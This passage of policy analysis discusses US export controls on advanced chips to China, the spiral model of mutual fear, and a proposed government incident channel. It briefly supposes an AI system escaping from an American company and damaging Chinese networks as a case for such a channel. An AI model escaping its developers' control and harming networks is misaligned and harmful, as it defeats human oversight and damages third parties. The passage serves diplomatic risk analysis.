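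Meanwhile, the United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. American officials can defend the restrictions as protection against a rival that might never slow down, but Chinese officials can just as reasonably see them as an attempt to win the AI race. The spiral model predicts that frightened rivals will interpret each other's precautions this way.

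The incident channel could be useful even if neither government trusts the other. If an AI system escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese networks, the US government could use the channel to tell China promptly that it was an accident. Players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap lack this kind of information. The warning would matter most when the incident looked like a deliberate attack, but China would then also have the most reason to doubt it.
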